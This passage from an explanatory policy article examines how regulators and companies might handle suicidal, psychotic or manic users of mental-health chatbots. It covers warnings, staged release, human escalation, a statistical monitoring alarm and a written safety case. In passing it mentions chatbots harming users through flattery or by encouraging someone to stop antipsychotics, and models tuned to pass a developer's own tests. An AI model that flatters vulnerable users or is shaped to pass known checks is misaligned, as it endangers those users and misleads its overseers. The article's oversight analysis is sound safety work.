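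A warning that the product is unproven for high-risk users avoids some of these problems. It is cheap and honest, doesn't require users to tell the company anything, and lets them and their doctors decide whether to use it. Stanza, an FDA-authorised digital therapy for the chronic pain condition fibromyalgia, provides a precedent. Its label rules out patients at risk of harming themselves, according to Innolitics.

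Users have to recognise that a warning applies to them. Someone with a delusion usually doesn't regard it as one, and mania can feel like excellent health. If a doctor prescribes the product, the warning works only if the patient has told the doctor about the symptoms it covers. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist did not know that she was suicidal, so warning the therapist could not have helped her. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group, told the FDA's advisers that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings and that users can shift quickly from mild problems to a crisis. A warning at sign-up won't help a user whose condition worsens three months later.

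Companies should still publish the warning, because omitting it implies that the evidence covers everyone. But the warning should count as information, not as a safeguard, because suicidal people may use a product even if its label excludes them.

### Releasing in stages and calling in people

In a staged release, a company first offers the chatbot to a small, closely supervised group, then expands if the results are good. This limits how many people a serious fault can hurt, and it suits a product that developers can correct quickly. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, advised the FDA to include people with several conditions in later-stage trials because they resemble real patients. A staged release could likewise include people with suicidal thoughts, if the company commits to admitting them at a definite stage. Otherwise, the company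 may expand to many more low-risk users and learn little about people at higher risk.

The main objections are that users become test subjects, perhaps without realising it, and that the early stages involve too few users to reveal rare harms. A supervised service can address the first objection by asking for consent, but a general-purpose chatbot that changes for hundreds of millions of people at once hardly can.

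Requiring human escalation means that a person must take over, or at least contact the user, when a chatbot detects a crisis. The argument for this is that a clinician can ask follow-up questions, judge how serious the danger is and arrange care. During the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times for safety reasons. But clinicians may not reach the user after an alert. In the second phase of the Sona study, they reached only 42% of the people who had triggered one.

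The other difficulty is the number of users. Spending half an hour on each of the estimated 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week would take 600,000 hours, or 15,000 full-time clinicians, not counting false alarms. The founder of a company whose app brings in licensed counsellors told the FDA's advisers that rules should require enough licensed staff for the number of users, since a company could otherwise comply on paper without having enough.

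Escalation can also drive people away. Those who turned to AI because they were afraid to tell a professional may stop disclosing suicidal thoughts if every mention leads to a phone call. The FDA recognises in its paper that too little and too much escalation can both be unsafe. A purpose-built product should have clinicians on call who can reach most of its users in danger. For a general-purpose chatbot, it is more realistic to require that it immediately offer a human crisis counsellor and that the company measure how many people accept.

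### Keeping access open

The last policy is to let high-risk people keep using the chatbot. Many have no therapist, and some have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else. If it suddenly refuses to talk, a suicidal person may feel rejected again or move to a worse product. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team warned the FDA's advisers against rigid approaches that tie a product to one diagnosis or to a prescription. He has a commercial interest, but patients do often have several conditions at once.

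This argument shows that refusing high-risk users has a downside, but not that giving them access is better, because nobody has measured whether they do better with a chatbot than without one. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking antipsychotics, the advice is more dangerous when that person has nobody else to talk to.

Companies can limit what a chatbot helps with and still let high-risk users talk to it. For example, it can decline to help a user who seems manic draft a resignation letter, or a suicidal user write a farewell note, while continuing the conversation. The JCOTS report recommends that laws target design features, and it links emotional harm to flattery, human-like design, features that prolong conversations and weak ways of ending them. Changing these features for every user would also protect people who never disclose anything.

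For general-purpose chatbots, the most defensible starting point is to keep access open and make the chatbot's behaviour safer. Screening users is hardly workable, and banning suicidal users would mostly teach them not to mention suicide. The case for restricting access is stronger when a company sells a product as treatment, because its users have reason to expect evidence that it works for people like them.

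### A monitoring rule and its limits

Anyone who accepts uncertainty in exchange for monitoring should decide in advance which result would count as a warning. Suppose that a company normally learns of 10 serious events a month among its users, such as suicide attempts or admissions with psychosis. The number will vary by chance. If the events are independent of each other and the underlying rate is steady, the probability of exactly *k* events in a month follows the Poisson distribution:

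*P*(*k*) = 10ᵏ*e*⁻¹⁰ / *k*!

If the true rate is 10 a month, an alarm set at 18 or more would sound falsely in about 1.4% of months, or one in 70. If the true rate doubled to 20, the alarm would sound in about 70% of months.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms when 10 events are normal | Chance per month of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 events | 4.9% of months | 84% |
| 18 events | 1.4% of months | 70% |
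| 20 events | 0.3% of months | 53% |

The best threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only starts a review, 16 is a sensible choice, because an unnecessary review every 20 months is minor compared with ten extra people harmed in a month. If it triggers the automatic withdrawal of a product that many people rely on, a higher threshold is easier to defend.

No threshold in the table detects small changes well. If the true rate rose by half, to 15 a month, an alarm at 18 would sound in only about a quarter of months. The rule can also miss a large change in a small group. If psychotic users normally account for two of the ten events and their rate triples, the expected total is 14, and the alarm would sound in about 17% of months. Companies should count suicidal and psychotic crises separately where they can, although the smaller numbers make each count less reliable.

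Under-reporting is a bigger problem. Suppose the company took its figure of 10 from health records but hears of only half the events among its own users. It would normally count five, and a doubling would bring the count to 10, so the alarm would sound in only 1.4% of months, which is its intended false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold to 11 to match the reports it receives would restore a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%, but the chance of catching a doubling would be only 42%. If reporting improves, perhaps because of news coverage, the alarm may sound even though the risk has not risen.

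The alarm can miss an increase in risk caused by a model update. If an update doubles the risk halfway through a month, that month's expected total rises from 10 to 15, which will probably not trigger the alarm. If the company first gives the update to 10% of users, the expected total rises only to 11, and the alarm has about a 3% chance of sounding.

Counting events separately for each version removes this dilution, but the numbers are still small. Among that tenth of users, the normal rate would be one event a month, and a doubled rate would be two. An alarm set at four or more events a month would go off falsely in 1.9% of months and catch the doubling in 14%. A staged release protects users partly by limiting how many are exposed, but this also leaves too few to reveal a problem. The company would have to keep each stage going for many months, and developers often replace a model before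 then. A product built on another company's model may even change without its maker choosing to change it. In its paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes.

If the company sets its normal level from the first months after release, that level will include any harm the chatbot was already causing. The rule would therefore miss a product that was dangerous from the first day unless it got worse. An alarm also doesn't show that the chatbot caused the harm. To find out, a company would need a causal comparison, such as one between people's weeks of heavy use and their other weeks.

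### One written safety argument

Trials, simulations and monitoring provide different kinds of evidence, so a company should have to set out in one document what each shows and what none of them shows. Engineers call such a document a safety case. It contains a specific claim about a product, the evidence, and the assumptions on which the claim depends.

The document should list the chatbot's user groups and identify those that were not tested. The table outlines such a list for an imaginary depression chatbot whose trial admitted people with passive thoughts of death but excluded people with a suicide plan, psychosis or mania.

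| Users | Trial | Other evidence | What the company can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with mild or moderate depression | Randomised comparison | Monitoring after release | Relieves symptoms on average over the period tested |
| People with passive thoughts of death | Small subgroup | Simulations, follow-up of alerts | A very large harm is unlikely; the benefit is uncertain |
| People planning suicide | None | Simulations, follow-up of alerts | Recognises most openly stated plans in tests; effect on attempts unknown |
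| People with psychosis or mania | None | Simulations, scattered reports | Known faults corrected; effect on the illness unknown |
| People who hide their condition | Some may have taken part, but nobody can identify them | Present in the monitoring totals, but not as a group | Effect unknown; alerts and screening may not work |

The company should add its estimate of how many users belong to each untested group, with a range, and the highest risk it considers plausible for that group. Readers can then calculate how bad the overall result could be. If the company can't put an upper limit on that risk, it should admit that it is releasing the product without knowing whether it is safe for these people.

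Good results from one method should not stand in for results from another, so a chatbot that does well with simulated manic users still counts as untested in real ones. The document should also not multiply the failure rates of safeguards as if they failed independently. Suppose the chatbot misses 10% of crises and a separate alert system also misses 10%. If both depend on what the user types, they may miss the same people, and as many as 10% of crises could get past both, rather than the 1% that multiplying gives.

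Outsiders need to be able to check the argument. Leo Celi and a colleague at MIT urged the FDA to require companies to provide an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients can test a model with simulated crises. They could then repeat the tests after every update. Jacobson proposed that developers test their models continuously themselves while the FDA audits the process. That is less work for the FDA, but an audit should include some tests the developer has not seen, because a company can otherwise tune its model to the tests it runs.

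Finally, the document should state which results would reverse the release, and the company should commit to them before it knows the results. For the imaginary depression chatbot, these could be:

- **Serious events:** the monthly count reaches 18, and a review within two weeks cannot explain the rise by growth in users or better reporting.
- **Simulations:** an updated model does worse than the previous one with psychotic, manic or suicidal users by more than a margin set in advance.
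- **Missed crises:** clinicians who read a random sample of conversations without alerts find more missed crises than the company assumed.
- **Human contact:** staff reach fewer people after an alert than the safety argument requires.
- **Trials:** a later trial that includes high-risk people crosses its boundary for harm.

After the second result, the company should restore the previous model. If too many crises are missed or too few contacts succeed, it should stop new sign-ups until it has fixed the problem. It should do both after an unexplained rise in serious events, since it wouldn't yet know whether the update or something else was responsible. If a trial shows harm in a particular group, the company should stop offering the chatbot to that group and change how the chatbot responds to members who use it anyway.

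A reversal needs its own safety plan. Some users will be in crisis on the day a product changes or disappears, and people can react badly to suddenly losing a chatbot they depend on. The company should keep an earlier, better-tested version ready, tell users what is changing and offer those at risk a way to reach a person. Few regulators would shut down a general-purpose chatbot entirely, so the reversal may apply to a single model version or feature, such as memory of earlier conversations.
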